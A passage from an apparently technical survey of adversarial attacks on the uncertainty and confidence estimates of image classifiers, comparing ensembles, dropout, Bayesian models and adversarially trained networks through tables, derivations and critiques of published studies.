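| EvNet | 53.2 | 54.9 | 13.1 | 94.3 |

At the higher noise level, PriorNet classifies every image as in-distribution and PostNet classifies every image as out-of-distribution. PostNet's decisions on house numbers have an average certified radius of 1.37, but this guarantee is for a detector that gives the same answer for every image. Kopetzki and colleagues call a certified wrong decision worse than an adversarial example. The noise probably causes much of the problem, because the threshold came from a validation set and noise can push nearly all images to the same side of it. EvNet at $\sigma=0.1$ has the most balanced results, but they are only slightly better than chance.

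### Steering the whole predictive distribution

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, let the attacker choose an entire distribution $q$ that the model should predict. The attack minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that target to the averaged prediction:

$$\min_\delta\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}q_k\log\frac{q_k}{\bar p_k(x+\delta)}.$$

With a uniform $q$, this is an underconfidence attack. If $q$ puts all its probability on class $c$, the sum reduces to $-\log\bar p_c$, so the stabilising and auto-target attacks are both special cases.

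The gradient is difficult to estimate because $\bar p_k$ is an average over the posterior and appears in a denominator. Suppose half the sampled models give a class probability 0.9, the other half give it 0.1, and all have the same slope of 1. The correct ratio of slope to probability is 1/0.5, or 2. If the attacker computes the ratio for one model at a time and averages the ratios, the result is 5.6. Using more models to compute each ratio reduces this bias but does not remove it.

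Arce and colleagues use *multi-level Monte Carlo* to remove the bias caused by a finite sample. At each step, the attacker draws a random level $\ell$ and samples $M_0 2^\ell$ models. The attacker computes the estimate from the full sample, subtracts the average of the estimates from its two halves, and divides the difference by the probability of drawing that level. The average of these results over many draws approaches the estimate that an infinite sample would give.

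Their classification test used MNIST digits, with the letters A to J as out-of-distribution images. At an $L_2$ radius of 0.5, the attack nearly eliminated the difference in entropy between digits and letters. Raising the entropy of digits was easier than lowering that of letters. Kopetzki and colleagues' results on house numbers show the same asymmetry for EvNet but not for DDNet.

The network in this test had only two hidden layers of ten units each, which may explain why it was so fragile. At the same radius on MNIST, PostNet, PriorNet and DDNet still had AUROCs between 82% and 99%, although those tests used different foreign images.

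A regression example makes clear what an underconfidence attack has to do. For Bayesian linear regression with known noise $\sigma^2$, the variance of a prediction is

$$\sigma^2+x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x,$$

where $\Lambda$ grows with the amount of training data. No change to the input affects the first term. With 1,000 training examples the second term was so small that the attack could not raise the variance. With only ten examples it could, by moving the input away from the training data. It also worked with 1,000 examples when the two input features had a correlation of 0.98, which leaves some directions poorly covered by data.

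To raise the variance on purpose, an attacker must therefore know where the model lacks data. In the uncorrelated regression problem, an attacker with a different dataset and a different prior found no successful attack on the variance at any radius. On a real task, predicting wine quality with a small Bayesian network, attackers with partial knowledge did almost as well as those with full access, unless they knew only the seven least informative of the eleven features. These attackers tried to raise the predicted quality as well as the variance, so the two results are not directly comparable.

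### Attacking dropout through the softmax

An indirect attack sometimes damages an uncertainty measure more than a direct one does. Galil and El-Yaniv tested both kinds by running ACE on dropout networks for ImageNet. The direct attack used the gradient of the entropy or variance over many random passes. The indirect attack switched dropout off and used the gradient of the ordinary softmax confidence. The table shows the resulting AURC times 1,000.

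| Network | Measure and passes | No attack | Radius 0.0005: indirect | Direct | Radius 0.005: indirect | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | Entropy, 30 | 95 | 343 | 323 | 623 | 588 |
| VGG16 | Entropy, 30 | 86 | 334 | 313 | 503 | 434 |
| VGG16 | Entropy, 10 | 87 | 333 | 308 | 408 | 521 |
| MobileNetV2 | Variance, 10 | 120 | 371 | 322 | 624 | 453 |
| VGG16 | Variance, 10 | 112 | 362 | 297 | 566 | 415 |

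The indirect attack did more damage in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception, which Galil and El-Yaniv do not explain, is VGG16 with ten passes at the larger radius. At a radius of 0.00005, the direct attack on entropy was slightly stronger.

The difference is largest for variance, which fits the gradient formula above. When a network makes a correct prediction with high confidence, its passes hardly differ, and the remaining differences depend mostly on which units dropout switched off. A single step along the variance gradient is therefore partly in a random direction. The softmax gradient doesn't have this noise, and lowering the confidence also makes the passes differ more. Testers who attack only the measure that a system reports can therefore overestimate its robustness.

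### Are ensembles more robust or less?

Galil and El-Yaniv found that ensembles resist ACE better than single networks, and that larger ensembles resist it better than smaller ones, but Ledda and colleagues found the ensemble the least robust of the methods they tested. The white-box results for ACE on ResNet50 networks partly explain this difference. They are again given as AURC times 1,000, and the last column is calculated from the error rate.

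| Networks in the ensemble | No attack | Radius 0.00005 | Radius 0.0005 | Radius 0.005 | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.9 | 86.1 | 269.0 | 555.4 | 582 |
| 3 | 65.3 | 74.4 | 176.9 | 533.4 | 565 |
| 5 | 63.8 | 71.2 | 154.8 | 523.3 | 559 |
| 10 | 63.0 | 68.8 | 133.7 | 510.5 | 556 |

At 0.0005 the ensembles have a large advantage. All three rank their predictions better than chance, while the single network does worse than chance. At 0.005 little of that advantage is left, as the single network reaches 95% of its worst possible AURC and the ensemble of ten reaches 92%.

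Averaging protects against small steps because the gradients $g_s$ of the individual networks partly cancel. A sign step of size $\epsilon$ changes the average confidence by about $\epsilon$ times the $L_1$ norm of the average gradient, and

$$\Big\lVert\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}g_s\Big\rVert_1\le\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\lVert g_s\rVert_1.$$

If two networks have gradients of (3, 4) and (3, −4), the average gradient has an L1 norm of 3, compared with 7 for each network alone. The smaller gradient slows the attacker down, but a larger radius or more steps can make up for it.

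The two studies differ in almost every other respect as well.

| | Galil and El-Yaniv | Ledda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
| Ensemble size | 3, 5 and 10 | 5 |
| Compared with | A single network | Dropout and DUQ |
| Goal | Reverse the ranking, keep the label | Lower the uncertainty, ignore the label |
| Access | White-box and black-box | White-box |
| Steps | One, shortened if the label changes | 150 |
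| White-box radii | 0.00005 to 0.005 | 0.004 to 0.031 |
| Main measure | AURC | Variance and entropy |

Their main claims do not contradict each other, because an ensemble can be better than one network and still worse than dropout. Ledda and colleagues left single networks out of their comparison.

At a radius of 0.0005, using dropout instead of plain softmax lowered the AURC under ACE by 8% to 9%, while using five ResNet50 networks instead of one lowered it by 42%. Although the architectures differed, these figures favour ensembles over dropout, the opposite of the order that Ledda and colleagues report.

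The radius probably accounts for much of this. The ensemble's clear advantage appears at 0.0005, which is an eighth of the smallest radius that Ledda and colleagues used and too small a change to store in an 8-bit image file. Their attack also had 150 steps to make five fixed networks agree, with an exact gradient at every step. The dropout networks changed at random on every pass, so the attacker had only noisy gradients, and the perturbation had to succeed on passes the attack had not used. Averaging over more than 30 passes would show how much of dropout's apparent robustness comes from this noise.

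The choice of measure also matters. Variances of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$ correspond to typical differences in probability of about 0.01 and 0.001, and a user would regard either model as certain. Dividing every image's variance by 100 would also not change the images' ranking or, therefore, the AURC. The mixture with CIFAR-100 is better evidence because it depends on the ranking, and there the stabilising attack broke the ensemble at 8/255.

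Ensembles keep more of their advantage over single networks when the attacker has no access to them. In the black-box version of ACE at a radius of 0.05, with ResNet50 networks as substitutes, the AURC rose to 381 for an ensemble of five and to 457 for a single ResNet50. With substitutes of other architectures, the ensemble's AURC rose to 291. Ledda and colleagues left black-box attacks to future work and suggested that using more than five networks might make an ensemble more robust. ACE's white-box results support this, but at a radius of 0.005 even ten networks made only a small difference.

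## Are attacks on confidence harder than attacks on predictions?

The difficulty of attacking confidence depends on how the attacker wants to change it. Lowering a confident prediction to about 50% never takes a larger perturbation than changing its label. Producing a confident wrong label always takes a perturbation at least as large as producing an ordinary wrong label. Raising the confidence in the predicted class can take a larger or smaller perturbation than any of these changes. These comparisons cover only the size of the smallest perturbation that works. Finding one can be harder when the attack must keep the label than when it may change it.

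### What "harder" can mean

One attack can be harder than another in at least five ways:

- It needs a larger radius. This depends only on the model and the image, not on the attacker's algorithm.
- It needs more queries, if the attacker has only black-box access.
- It needs more gradient steps.
- Its perturbations transfer less well to other models.
- It needs more knowledge, such as the true labels or the model's scores.

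Comparing attacks also requires fixing the attacker's goal first, because four different goals are often confused. In this section, underconfidence and overconfidence attacks never change the predicted label.

| Goal | Predicted label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Underconfidence | Unchanged | Below a target |
| Overconfidence | Unchanged | Above a target |
| Wrong label | Changed | Any value |
| Confident wrong label | Changed | Above a target |

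### The continuity argument

Suppose a network predicts class $a$ for an image $x$ with confidence above 50%, and some permitted perturbation $\delta$ changes the predicted class. The argument that causing underconfidence is no harder than changing the prediction has three premises.

1. The softmax probabilities change continuously with the input. Weighted sums, ReLU units and the softmax are all continuous functions, so a network built from them is continuous too.
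2. The attacker may use any shortened perturbation $t\delta$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. Norm balls are convex, and so is the set of valid images, so the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$ stays inside both.
3. The lead of class $a$ over its closest rival, $g(t)=p_a(x+t\delta)-\max_{j\ne a}p_j(x+t\delta)$, is positive at $t=0$ and negative at $t=1$.

If the gap between the probability of class $a$ and the highest other probability changes continuously from positive to negative, it must be zero somewhere in between. At the first point where it is zero, class $a$ is tied with another class. Two equal probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so the confidence there is at most 50%. Just before the tie, the label is still $a$, and the attacker can bring the confidence as close to the tied value as they like.

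Let $r_{\text{under}}$, $r_{\text{wrong}}$ and $r_{\text{conf}}$ be the smallest radii for an underconfidence attack with a target between 50% and the starting confidence, a wrong label, and a confident wrong label. Then

$$r_{\text{under}}\le r_{\text{wrong}}\le r_{\text{conf}}.$$

The second inequality doesn't need continuity, because every confident wrong label is also a wrong label.

The argument requires only that the straight line from the perturbed image back to the original stay within the perturbation limit, which is a weaker condition than full convexity. It therefore also covers the non-convex $L_0$ limit, because shrinking a perturbation never changes additional pixels.

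An attacker can turn a successful label attack into an attack on confidence by bisection. The attacker halves the interval between the original and the adversarial image, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Ten halvings take ten extra queries and locate a decision boundary to within a thousandth of the perturbation's length. Because the method uses only predicted labels, a black-box attacker who never sees a score can still bring a confident prediction down to about 50%.

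### Where the argument stops

With many classes, a prediction can start below 50% confidence, and the confidence may then be higher when the two leading classes tie than it was on the original image. In an ImageNet example from *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph "Samoyed" with 40.1% confidence, and a label attack at radius 0.03 made it 76% confident in another breed. The two leading classes were tied at some point during the attack, possibly at 45% each, so the label attack alone doesn't show that the confidence ever fell.

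A separate underconfidence attack at the same radius did lower the confidence, to 2.3%, with the label unchanged. Its loss combines the cross-entropy for the true class with $\lambda$ times the cross-entropy for a uniform distribution. At the minimum, the true class has probability

$$\frac{1+\lambda/K}{1+\lambda},$$

and it leads every other class by $1/(1+\lambda)$. With ten classes and $\lambda=5$, the true class gets 0.25 and the others 0.083 each. A larger $\lambda$ lowers the confidence further but leaves a smaller lead, and on CIFAR-10 more labels then changed. Such a low target can take a larger radius than a wrong label does. To change the label, one rival has to overtake the predicted class, whereas a confidence of 0.25 requires at least three other classes to share the rest of the probability.

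Entropy is never less than $-\log\max_kp_k$, so when the top two classes tie, it is at least $\log 2$, or 0.693. But a prediction over 1,000 classes with 90% on one class and the rest spread evenly already has an entropy of 1.02. If a label attack moved this prediction through an even split between two classes, entropy and confidence would both be lower at the split, at 0.693 and 50%.

A tie between two classes guarantees very little about epistemic measures. The sampled models can all make the same tied prediction, in which case their mutual information is zero, and the concentration of a Dirichlet model can take any value at a tie. DUQ is an exception, because at a tie the distance from the features to each of the two class centroids is at least half the distance between the centroids.

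The argument does not apply to overconfidence attacks, because they try to raise confidence, and confidence is low when the top two classes are tied. There may be no permitted perturbation that raises confidence to the target.

Finally, the argument holds only if the attacker can take small steps. An attacker on a graph neural network can add or remove a connection but not half of one. With two classes, a node with 55% confidence has a logit of 0.2. If every useful change moves the logit by at least 0.3, any single change either raises the confidence or flips the label. *The Confidence Trap* found this pattern in practice. A gradient attack that tried to lower confidence without changing the label succeeded on 76 of 100 nodes, and most of its failures were on nodes that started at around 55% confidence. Raising the confidence to nearly 100% was easy. The paper's own algorithm succeeded on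 all 100 nodes by predicting which changes would flip the label, restoring the label when it flipped anyway, and keeping several candidate graphs at once.

8-bit images also change in steps, but the steps are much smaller. When the attack radius is several grey levels, an attacker can change one colour value by one level at a time, which normally changes the probabilities very little.

### A two-class linear example

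In a linear model with two classes, all four goals reduce to moving one logit. A confidence of 0.95 corresponds to a logit of $\ln(0.95/0.05)=2.94$. In the next table, the weights have an $L_1$ norm of 100, so an $L_\infty$ perturbation of radius $\epsilon$ moves the logit by at most $100\epsilon$.

| Goal | Final logit | Shift | Smallest radius, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the confidence to 0.6 | 0.41 | 2.54 | 6.5 |
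| Reach the decision boundary | 0 | 2.94 | 7.5 |
| Raise the confidence to 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.65 | 4.2 |
| Raise the confidence to 0.999 | 6.91 | 3.96 | 10.1 |
| Wrong label with confidence 0.95 | −2.94 | 5.89 | 15.0 |

Confidence must fall before the label changes, but the attack reaches underconfidence only one grey level earlier. Overconfidence can be the easiest goal or harder than a wrong label, depending on the target confidence. Overconfidence and a wrong label are equally hard to cause when reaching the target means doubling the logit, which squares the odds. From an original confidence of 0.95, the odds rise from 19 to 361, a confidence of 0.997. From 0.6, they rise from 1.5 to 2.25, a confidence of only 0.69. So when a prediction is already uncertain, it is easier to cause a wrong label than to raise confidence in the original label to even a moderately high level.

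The same model shows why keeping the label complicates a gradient attack. Each step of 2/255 moves the logit by 0.78. After three steps the confidence is 0.64, and the fourth step changes the label. An attack with this fixed step size therefore never reaches 0.6 with the label intact, even though doing so takes a smaller perturbation than changing the label. To reach 0.6, the attack has to shorten its last step.

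### Query counts in both directions

Obadinma and colleagues compared how many queries an attack needs to lower a network's confidence and to raise it. They took all test images with a confidence within one percentage point of 80% or 90% and used random search to lower or raise it by ten percentage points. The table gives averages over three trained networks.

| Network and data | Start | Queries to lose ten points | Queries to gain ten points | Average confidence after the gain |
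|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 90% | 8.5 | 36.5 | 99.0% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 80% | 6.5 | 9.8 | 91.3% |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 90% | 39.4 | 225.6 | 98.8% |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 80% | 17.5 | 30.0 | 89.5% |
| ResNet-50, traffic signs | 90% | 11.7 | 98.5 | 99.1% |
| ResNet-50, traffic signs | 80% | 9.2 | 18.6 | 91.0% |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 90% | 20.0 | 883.7 | 97.1% |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 80% | 8.8 | 55.8 | 90.0% |
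| ViT, Caltech-101 | 90% | 264.7 | 700.7 | 93.2% |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 80% | 149.5 | 323.9 | 86.0% |
| ViT, traffic signs | 90% | 31.0 | 235.3 | 96.5% |
| ViT, traffic signs | 80% | 16.1 | 140.1 | 89.6% |

Lowering the confidence took fewer queries than raising it in all twelve comparisons. The percentage scale explains part of the difference. In a two-class model, falling from 90% to 80% takes a logit shift of 0.81, while rising from 90% to 99% takes 2.40, about three times as much. Falling from 80% to 70% takes 0.54 and rising from 80% to 90% takes 0.81, a ratio of 1.5. The measured query ratios for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 are 4.3 from 90% and 1.5 from 80%, so the logit scale accounts for the whole difference at 80% and much of it at 90%.

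Raising confidence by ten points from 90% would require 100% confidence, which a softmax with finite logits can't reach, so the algorithm stops once confidence is above 99%. The ViT results from 90% are less reliable. On CIFAR-100, the mean and median are both 883.7, which suggests that very few attacks reached the target within the 1,000-step limit.

Without matched starting points, the order of difficulty can reverse. In the main CIFAR-100 experiment, the overconfidence attack on ResNet-50 took 16 queries on average and the underconfidence attack took 74. Many images already had a confidence near 100%, so the overconfidence attack needed a median of only one query, while the underconfidence attack had to lower the confidence almost to a tie between the top two classes. ViT was less confident to begin with, and the overconfidence attack on it took 525 queries on average, compared with 119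 for the underconfidence attack.

Expected calibration error (ECE) also has different limits for overconfidence and underconfidence attacks. If every confidence rises to 1, ECE equals the error rate, $1-q$ for a model with accuracy $q$. If every confidence falls to $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, ECE is $q-1/K$. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 these limits are 0.12 and 0.87, so a perfect overconfidence attack looks much weaker than a mediocre underconfidence attack. *The Confidence Trap* gives a formula in which ECE under an ideal overconfidence attack rises with accuracy, which contradicts the definition of ECE.

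### Comparisons with label attacks

None of these query counts comes from an attack that aimed to cause a wrong label. Galil and El-Yaniv argue that attacks on confidence inherently need smaller perturbations than attacks on labels.

Their data allow a rough test of this claim. ACE halves its step whenever the label changes. For ResNet50 with a starting radius of 0.0005, the average radius after halving was 0.000422. Each image that needed halving ended with a radius of at most 0.00025, so at most 31% of the images needed it. For correct predictions, ACE's full step is the same as FGSM's, so FGSM at this radius would have reduced the network's accuracy from 76% to no lower than about 45%. At the same radius, ACE made the confidence ranking worse than random. The ranking was also worse than random for EfficientNetB0, where at most 22% of the images needed a shorter step.

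At a starting radius of 0.005, the average radius for ResNet50 was 0.0022, so at least 55% of the images would have changed label at the full step. Confidence attacks therefore have an advantage at very small radii. Once the radius is large enough for them to reverse the ranking almost completely, a single-step label attack is also highly effective.

Ledda and colleagues also claim that their attacks manipulate uncertainty more effectively than attacks that must also cause a misclassification. They matched the radius and the number of steps, which few other studies do. But the result is nearly guaranteed, because an attacker who can minimise uncertainty anywhere in the ball can always do at least as well as one restricted to the part with a wrong label. In the linear example, going from 0.95 to 0.999 confidence takes a shift of 3.96 if the label stays the same and 9.85 if it must change.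 The experiment therefore compares attacks that cause overconfidence with attacks that cause a confident wrong label. It doesn't show that uncertainty is easier to attack than the label alone, and it leaves out underconfidence attacks.

Their segmentation test supports the same conclusion. Forcing the whole image towards one wrong class changed the labels over a large region but did not lower the uncertainty as much as forcing it towards the most common class.

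In practice, making a classifier confidently wrong may be little harder than making it wrong. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text descriptions. Strong 100-step attacks aimed at the label, with a radius of only 1/255, also lowered the model's entropy on most of 16 datasets, which means its predictions became more confident.

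This would be explained by attackers having a larger radius than they need to change the label. Carlini and Wagner found that repeated sign steps could change labels on an undefended CIFAR-10 network with an average $L_\infty$ perturbation of 0.0078, a quarter of the usual 8/255. In a linear model, an attacker with four times the necessary radius can move the logit from 2.94 to −8.8, which gives the wrong class a confidence of 99.98%. Differences in the required radius therefore matter mostly for robust networks and for very small perturbations.

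*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, an early draft with empty results tables, states that overconfidence is easier to cause than underconfidence, the opposite of what Obadinma and colleagues' query counts suggest. It cites a gap of 0.85 between confidence and accuracy that PGD produced on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.02, which is larger than the gap from the paper's underconfidence attack. But PGD was attacking the label, so most of its gap comes from lost accuracy. The underconfidence attack had to keep the label and aimed for a confidence of 0.25, so its gap could be at most 0.75, even if every prediction was correct.

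### Saturation, sampling noise and transfer

A perturbation can exist within the radius and still be hard to find, for example because the confidence saturates and its gradient becomes small. For two classes, the slope of the confidence $p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.048 at a confidence of 0.95 and 0.001 at 0.999. An overconfidence attack's gradients therefore shrink as it succeeds, while an underconfidence or label attack on a very confident prediction starts with small gradients that grow as the confidence falls. Saturation is a flaw in the attack and doesn't protect the model, since an objective based on logits avoids the problem for all four goals.

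Randomness in a network makes underconfidence attacks harder, more than it does attacks with other goals. If the lead of the predicted class varies between dropout passes with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 30 passes has a standard error of 0.037. An attacker who wants the label to survive about 98% of fresh evaluations must then leave a lead of at least 0.07 instead of bringing the classes to a tie. An attack that changes the label can avoid this uncertainty by going well past the decision boundary. When Galil and El-Yaniv ran the black-box version of ACE on dropout networks, accuracy was no longer exactly constant, and for VGG16 with ten passes it varied between 73.04% and 73.18%.

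Attacks meant to preserve the predicted label can also change it when they are transferred to another model. Obadinma and colleagues computed underconfidence examples on ViT with PGD and tested them on an ensemble of ViT and ResNet-50. The ensemble's average confidence fell from 92.0% to 63.7%, but its ECE rose only from 0.028 to 0.048. Because ECE is at least the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, accuracy must have fallen from at least 89.2% to at most 68.5%, a loss of at least 20.7 points. The perturbations therefore changed many of the ensemble's labels, although they had preserved ViT's. For the random-search version, the same calculation gives a loss of at least nine points. An attacker who needs the label to stay the same on an unseen model must therefore leave a margin or be able to query that model.

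The attacker's level of access can matter more than the goal. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested a confidence check in a separate, independently trained model. The check remained reliable when the attacker had no access to that model, became less reliable when the attacker could query it, and failed completely when the attacker had its gradients.

### An experiment that would settle the question

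Published comparisons usually change several things at once: the starting confidence, the target, the number of steps, the rule for saving an image, and whether the label may change. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared all four goals under the same conditions, but three come close, each in a different respect.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues used the same PGD attack to raise and lower confidence on every item at 8/255, which gives the range of confidence an attacker can reach without changing the answer. For one model, these ranges overlapped for practically all pairs of a correct and an incorrect item with the same answer. For another, they overlapped for only 36% to 44%. Because the answer stays fixed, the ranges don't measure how hard it would be to change. Arce and colleagues raised the entropy of digits and lowered that of letters, so the direction and the type of image changed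 together. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) tested the same defences with PGD and with an attack on entropy, and found that an adversarially trained model did worse under the entropy attack than its robustness to standard attacks suggested. This test compared defences and did not measure the effort each attack requires.

A matched experiment would take one set of images and find the smallest successful radius for each goal on each image. It would need the following controls:

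1. Group the images by starting confidence, and separate correct predictions from wrong ones.
2. Set the confidence targets as equal shifts in the logits as well as equal numbers of percentage points.
3. Use the same search algorithm for every goal, with an objective based on logits and the same number of forward and backward passes.
4. Save the best image for the goal in question, and let the search pass through images with the wrong label on its way to one with the right label.
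5. Round the result to 8 bits, and evaluate random networks on passes that the attack did not use.
6. Repeat the test with black-box access and on unseen models, checking the label on the model under attack.

The results would show how much smaller the radius for underconfidence is than the radius for a wrong label on real networks, and how the radius for overconfidence compares with both. Mutual information and Dirichlet concentration would need their own targets, since the continuity argument doesn't cover them.

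The continuity argument can also be used to check the search. If an image starts above 50% confidence and the experiment reports a larger radius for lowering that confidence to 60% than for changing the label, the underconfidence search has failed. The experimenter can correct the radius by moving back along the successful label perturbation until the original label returns.

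## Do defences against label attacks protect uncertainty?

Adversarial training rewards a network for giving the true class a high probability under attack, and its objective has no separate term for uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues (2024) argue that it protects uncertainty anyway, so users can rely on existing robust models instead of building a separate defence. Three other studies found less protection. The strongest robust models limit how far an attacker can move their uncertainty, but most are badly underconfident before any attack.

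### The uncertainty span

Most uncertainty attacks either raise or lower the uncertainty of each image. The maximum miscalibration attack picks a direction for each image, and the random confidence attack stops at some point in between. Ledda and colleagues therefore measure the whole range of entropy an attacker can reach, which they call the *uncertainty span*. Its width for an image $x$ is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}H\big(p(x+\delta)\big)-\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}H\big(p(x+\delta)\big).$$

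They approximate the two ends with two runs of PGD. The stabilising attack from their 2023 paper finds the low end, and the other run finds the high end by minimising the cross-entropy to a uniform target, $-\frac1K\sum_k\log p_k(x+\delta)$. Neither run has to keep the label. The model's score is the average width over a test set, and lower is better. A weak attack misses the extremes, so the measured width is a lower bound on the true width.

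The paper's displayed definition of the two attacks has its signs swapped, so it maximises uncertainty for the overconfidence attack and minimises it for the underconfidence attack. The directions are correct in the sentence introducing the definition and in the losses used in the experiments.

### The two-class argument

The theoretical case for adversarial training assumes two classes and unlimited data. Suppose a share $z$ of all images that look like $x$ belong to class A. Ordinary training with cross-entropy is then optimal when the network gives class A a probability of exactly $z$. Now let an attacker lower the probability of either class by $\beta$. If the network outputs $\alpha$ for class A, its expected loss is

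$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta)-(1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives

$$\alpha=z-\beta(2z-1),\qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha-\tfrac12=(1-2\beta)\big(z-\tfrac12\big).$$

The second form shows that the attacker's presence multiplies the best output's distance from an even split by $1-2\beta$. With $z=0.9$ and $\beta=0.1$, the network should output 0.82 instead of 0.9. Its entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.471, so an adversarially trained network is underconfident on clean images.

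Ledda and colleagues conclude that, with two classes, a network that resists label attacks also keeps attackers from reaching maximum entropy, because a label attack has to pass through that point. They also argue that the higher a network's starting entropy, the harder it is for an overconfidence attack to push the entropy down to any given low value.

That second step is informal, because a higher starting entropy helps only if the attacker can't also move the entropy further. The worked example uses the same $\beta$ for both networks, so it shows only the theorem's contribution.

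| Network | Output for class A | Output under attack | Entropy under attack | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.90 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.500 to 0 | 0.500 |
| Adversarial training | 0.82 | 0.72 to 0.92 | 0.593 to 0.279 | 0.314 |

The attacker controls the same range of probability, 0.2, in both rows. The span shrinks only because entropy changes more slowly near an even split. A real gain in robustness would require a smaller $\beta$, but the derivation takes $\beta$ as given.

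The formula also fails for unambiguous images, which make up most of a dataset like CIFAR-10. At $z=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ it gives an output of 0.9, with a loss of $-\log0.8$, or 0.22, whereas an output of 1 would have a loss of only $-\log0.9$, or 0.11. The formula excludes an output of 1 because it rests on the assumption that the attacker can shift the output by $\beta$ in both directions, but no probability can rise above 1 and none of these images belong to class B. Real robust models are probably underconfident for another reason as well. They train on attacked images, which they often get wrong, so moderate confidence is appropriate on those images and may carry over to the clean images nearby.

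Adversarial training protects correct predictions against underconfidence attacks wherever it makes the worst-case cross-entropy low. If the worst-case cross-entropy for an image is at most $\ell$, the true class keeps a probability of at least $e^{-\ell}$ everywhere in the ball, regardless of the number of classes. For example, a worst-case loss of 0.5 guarantees a confidence of at least 0.606 in the correct label. Adversarial training gives no similar bound on confidence when the prediction is wrong or the image belongs to none of the classes.

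### Tests on 23 robust models

Ledda and colleagues measured the span of 15 CIFAR-10 models and 8 ImageNet models from RobustBench. They used 8,000 test images per dataset, 150 PGD steps, and the usual $L_\infty$ radii of 8/255 and 4/255. They also computed a signed version of ECE that leaves out the absolute value. It equals the overall accuracy minus the average confidence, with each confidence rounded to the middle of its bin, so a positive score means underconfidence. (The printed formula has the opposite sign from the reported values.)

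The table shows seven of the models, named by first author: Addepalli (2022), Peng (2023), Gowal (2021), Engstrom (2019) and Xu (2023) for CIFAR-10, and Liu (2023) and Engstrom (2019) for ImageNet. The last three columns give accuracy minus confidence.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Mean span | No attack | Overconfidence attack | Underconfidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
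| Addepalli, ResNet-18 | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.335 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Peng, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.368 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Gowal, WideResNet-70-16 | 88.7% | 66.1% | 0.555 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| Engstrom, ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.821 | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.22 |
| Xu, WideResNet-28-10 | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.920 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Liu, ConvNeXt-L (ImageNet) | 78.0% | 58.5% | 1.348 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
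| Engstrom, ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 62.6% | 29.2% | 2.272 | 0.06 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

The ImageNet spans are larger mainly because entropy can reach 6.91 over 1,000 classes, compared with 2.30 over ten. The spans in the table are 15% to 40% of the maximum entropy on CIFAR-10 and 20% to 33% on ImageNet.

Without an attack, 21 of the 23 models were underconfident, as the theory predicts. The overconfidence attack made only five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models overconfident on average. These low counts don't show strong protection, because the attack brought average confidence closer to accuracy for 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models. The ResNet-18 by Addepalli and colleagues, for example, has an accuracy of about 86% and an average confidence of about 47%, and it is still far underconfident after the attack.

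One CIFAR-10 model had an even smaller span of 0.149. It contains a neural ODE, a component that solves a differential equation and is known to mask gradients. Ledda and colleagues mark its result as unreliable, since all their attacks need gradients.

The experiment on foreign images is better evidence for protection, because it tests whether entropy still ranks foreign images above familiar ones after an attack. The experiment mixed the 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 images from ten CIFAR-100 classes and lowered the entropy of the foreign images only. AUROC measured how well entropy separated the two groups. (A table caption calls this an underconfidence attack, but the text and the results fit an overconfidence attack.) At a radius of 8/255, AUROC fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68 for five of six robust models. For the sixth, Xu and colleagues' model, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35.

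With MNIST digits as the foreign images, AUROC fell by only 0.03 to 0.09, but five of the six models had started at just 0.60 to 0.78, which is poor for images so unlike CIFAR-10. None of these tests included an undefended model. For comparison, the paper cites the 2023 study, in which the same kind of attack at 8/255 made dropout networks and ensembles fail completely. That study used different models and a different mixture of images, but the gap is large enough that adversarial training probably explains much of it.

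### What a small span can hide

A model that always outputs the uniform distribution has a span of zero and is useless. Less extreme versions of this problem occur in practice because temperature scaling can shrink the span. Suppose a two-class model has a logit of 2 and an attacker can move it by 1.5 in either direction. The entropy then ranges from 0.132 to 0.663, a span of 0.531. Dividing the logit by 10 reduces the span to 0.015. The attacker can still move the logit just as far relative to the logits of other inputs, so a ranking of predictions by confidence is just as easy to reverse.

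The span seems to measure a model's underconfidence at least as much as its resistance to attack. Among the CIFAR-10 models, excluding the one with masked gradients, a small span has a rank correlation of 0.84 with underconfidence on clean images and 0.44 with high robust accuracy. On ImageNet the correlations are 0.58 and 0.55, but eight models are too few for either to mean much.

Addepalli and colleagues' model ranked second, which Ledda and colleagues take as a sign that high-entropy models may be robust to uncertainty attacks in general. Scaling each model to the same average confidence before measuring its span would show how much of this apparent robustness is real.

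### ACE against an adversarially trained network

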